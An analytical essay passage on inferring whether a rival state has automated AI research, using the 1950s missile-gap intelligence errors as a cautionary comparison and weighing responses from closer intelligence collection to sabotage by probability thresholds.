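Small technical details can be more useful evidence than grand plans. For example, Zhipu's agent found the source of a numerical error, and the fix is now part of an open-source project. Outsiders can inspect the fix and confirm that it works, but they have to rely on Zhipu's account of how much of the work the agent did alone.

A lab can easily understate its compute, so an analyst who sees a sudden rise in the capability residual should look for hidden chips before looking for hidden researchers.

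### The missile gap

American intelligence made a similar inference in the late 1950s and got it badly wrong. The Soviet Union tested an intercontinental missile in August 1957 and launched Sputnik on the same type of rocket that October. Analysts could see the launches and knew roughly what Soviet industry could build. In August 1958, a national intelligence estimate projected that the Soviet Union could have 100 intercontinental missiles in 1960 and perhaps 500 in 1961, or 1962 at the latest.

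In June 1961 the estimate for that year was down to between 50 and 100 launchers. By September, after satellites had photographed much of the country, it had fallen to between 10 and 25, still above the true number of about four.

The launches were real, and the estimate of what Soviet factories could do may have been reasonable. The mistake was to assume that the Soviet Union would build missiles as fast as it could. Its first missile was huge and slow to fuel, and Soviet leaders chose to wait for a better one. An analyst who finds that a Chinese model could automate research would make the same mistake by assuming that China has already used it to do so.

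Soviet leaders made their missile numbers harder to estimate by boasting. In 1959 Nikita Khrushchev said that one factory had produced 250 missiles with hydrogen warheads in a year. American spy planes had found almost no deployed missiles, but they had photographed only part of the country, so the lack of sightings was weak evidence that few were deployed. The institutions making the estimates also had their own interests. The Air Force, which wanted more missiles of its own, tended to give the highest figures, and the Army and Navy gave lower ones.

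Satellite photographs of the launch sites finally corrected the estimate, because they were a new kind of evidence that did not share the weaknesses of the old. The comparison is discouraging for AI, since satellites cannot photograph a research programme in the same way.

Intelligence agencies can underestimate a rival's progress as well as exaggerate it. On 20 September 1949, three weeks after the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb, a CIA estimate gave mid-1953 as the most probable date for that first bomb.

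### What different probabilities could justify

A probability becomes useful when a government compares it with the costs of acting. A response is worth making if

probability that the threat is real × harm avoided if it is real > cost of the response

Dividing the harm a response causes by the harm it avoids gives the lowest probability of the threat that justifies the response. In the next table, the threat is that automation has doubled the rival's pace. The values are invented, on a scale where 100 is the harm from ignoring the threat if it is real.

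| Response | Cost | Harm avoided if the threat is real | Worth it above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closer collection | 0.1 | 5 | 2% |
| Diplomatic query | 0.5 | 5 | 10% |
| Demand for verification | 5 | 20 | 25% |
| Sabotage | 15 | 20 | 75% |

With these values, a single alarm that leaves the probability at 10% clearly justifies closer collection and narrowly justifies a diplomatic query. It does not justify a demand for verification, and it falls far short of justifying sabotage.

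Closer collection means looking for evidence that would distinguish between the explanations. Analysts could test the rival's latest open model on new private questions, check whether it has rented chips abroad, and find out whether well-known researchers have moved to work they don't discuss. A false alarm mainly wastes effort, although spying that the rival discovers can raise tensions.

A government can ask its rival directly what is going on, and may have a diplomatic channel for doing so. ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Policy Analyst Attacks America's New 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) reports that Washington and Beijing agreed on 26 September to set up a formal AI dialogue, with the next session planned for November. After meeting Xi Jinping that month, President Trump said the two had agreed to "joint guardrails", according to jacquesthibs, though China's record of the meeting gives little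 detail. A government that is hiding something will probably deny it, so its answer may be weak evidence. However, a rival with an innocent explanation could offer evidence for it, such as details of a new data centre. Asking also reveals what the asking government can see, which may help the rival hide better.

A demand for verification, such as inspections or access to computing records, could resolve far more of the uncertainty. But the rival would surely ask for the same access in return, and the United States may refuse. ChinaTechNews' *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026) reports that on the day of the agreement on dialogue, Trump rejected cooperation with China on AI, saying "When you’re leading, you don’t open it up to each other". MIRI adds that a government would have to examine very carefully any transparency it obtained by threats.

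Sabotage has the highest threshold partly because it may not achieve much. MIRI argues that it would only delay a rival, because developers who notice tampering can go back to a saved version of the model. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear programme, probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. In tabletop exercises that MIRI describes, the American and Chinese teams commonly sabotaged each other's projects, and both kept advancing, but more slowly.

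The threshold for sabotage depends heavily on how well it works. If it avoided 50 units of harm instead of 20, a 30% probability would be enough. If it avoided less than 15, it would not be worth doing even if the threat were certain.

### The case for acting on pace alone

A government that thinks missing a threat would be catastrophic will set much lower thresholds. AI Frontiers describes a state that suspects a breakthrough and must choose between waiting for clearer information and attacking in the belief that retaliation would be less bad than permanent domination. If the harm from ignoring a real threat were ten times as large as in the table, and the downside of sabotage stayed the same, the threshold for sabotage would fall from 75% to 7.5%, which a single weak alarm would be enough to exceed.

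This result is uncomfortable, but it doesn't make sabotage the best choice, because larger stakes also make the other responses more valuable. At a probability of 10%, a demand for verification would avoid as much expected harm as sabotage at a third of the cost, provided the rival complied. The calculation also treats the cost of sabotage as fixed, but a rival that saw the stakes the same way might retaliate much harder.

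A better argument for acting on pace is that if a government fears a rival pulling far ahead, it may not matter whether AI or people are responsible. The relevant probability would then be 21%, not 10%, and the government could respond earlier by skipping the slow and uncertain work of finding the cause. Responding early matters because a rival that speeds up fivefold may gain a three-year lead before anyone knows why.

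That reasoning supports preparing early, since a government can build up its defences, secure its own labs and open talks without knowing the cause. It is a poor basis for an attack. At 21%, nearly four in five attacks would hit a rival whose pace had not doubled. Some of the rest would hit a lab that had hired well, had a good idea or was catching up from far behind. A lab that is catching up gains no lead from a doubled pace until it passes the frontier. With several developers to watch, false alarms would be common, so attacking on every alarm would probably start a conflict by mistake.

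Acting on the pace of progress would also damage the evidence. If fast public progress could lead to an attack, Chinese labs would have a strong reason to stop publishing model weights, and American analysts would lose the scores that are hardest to fake.
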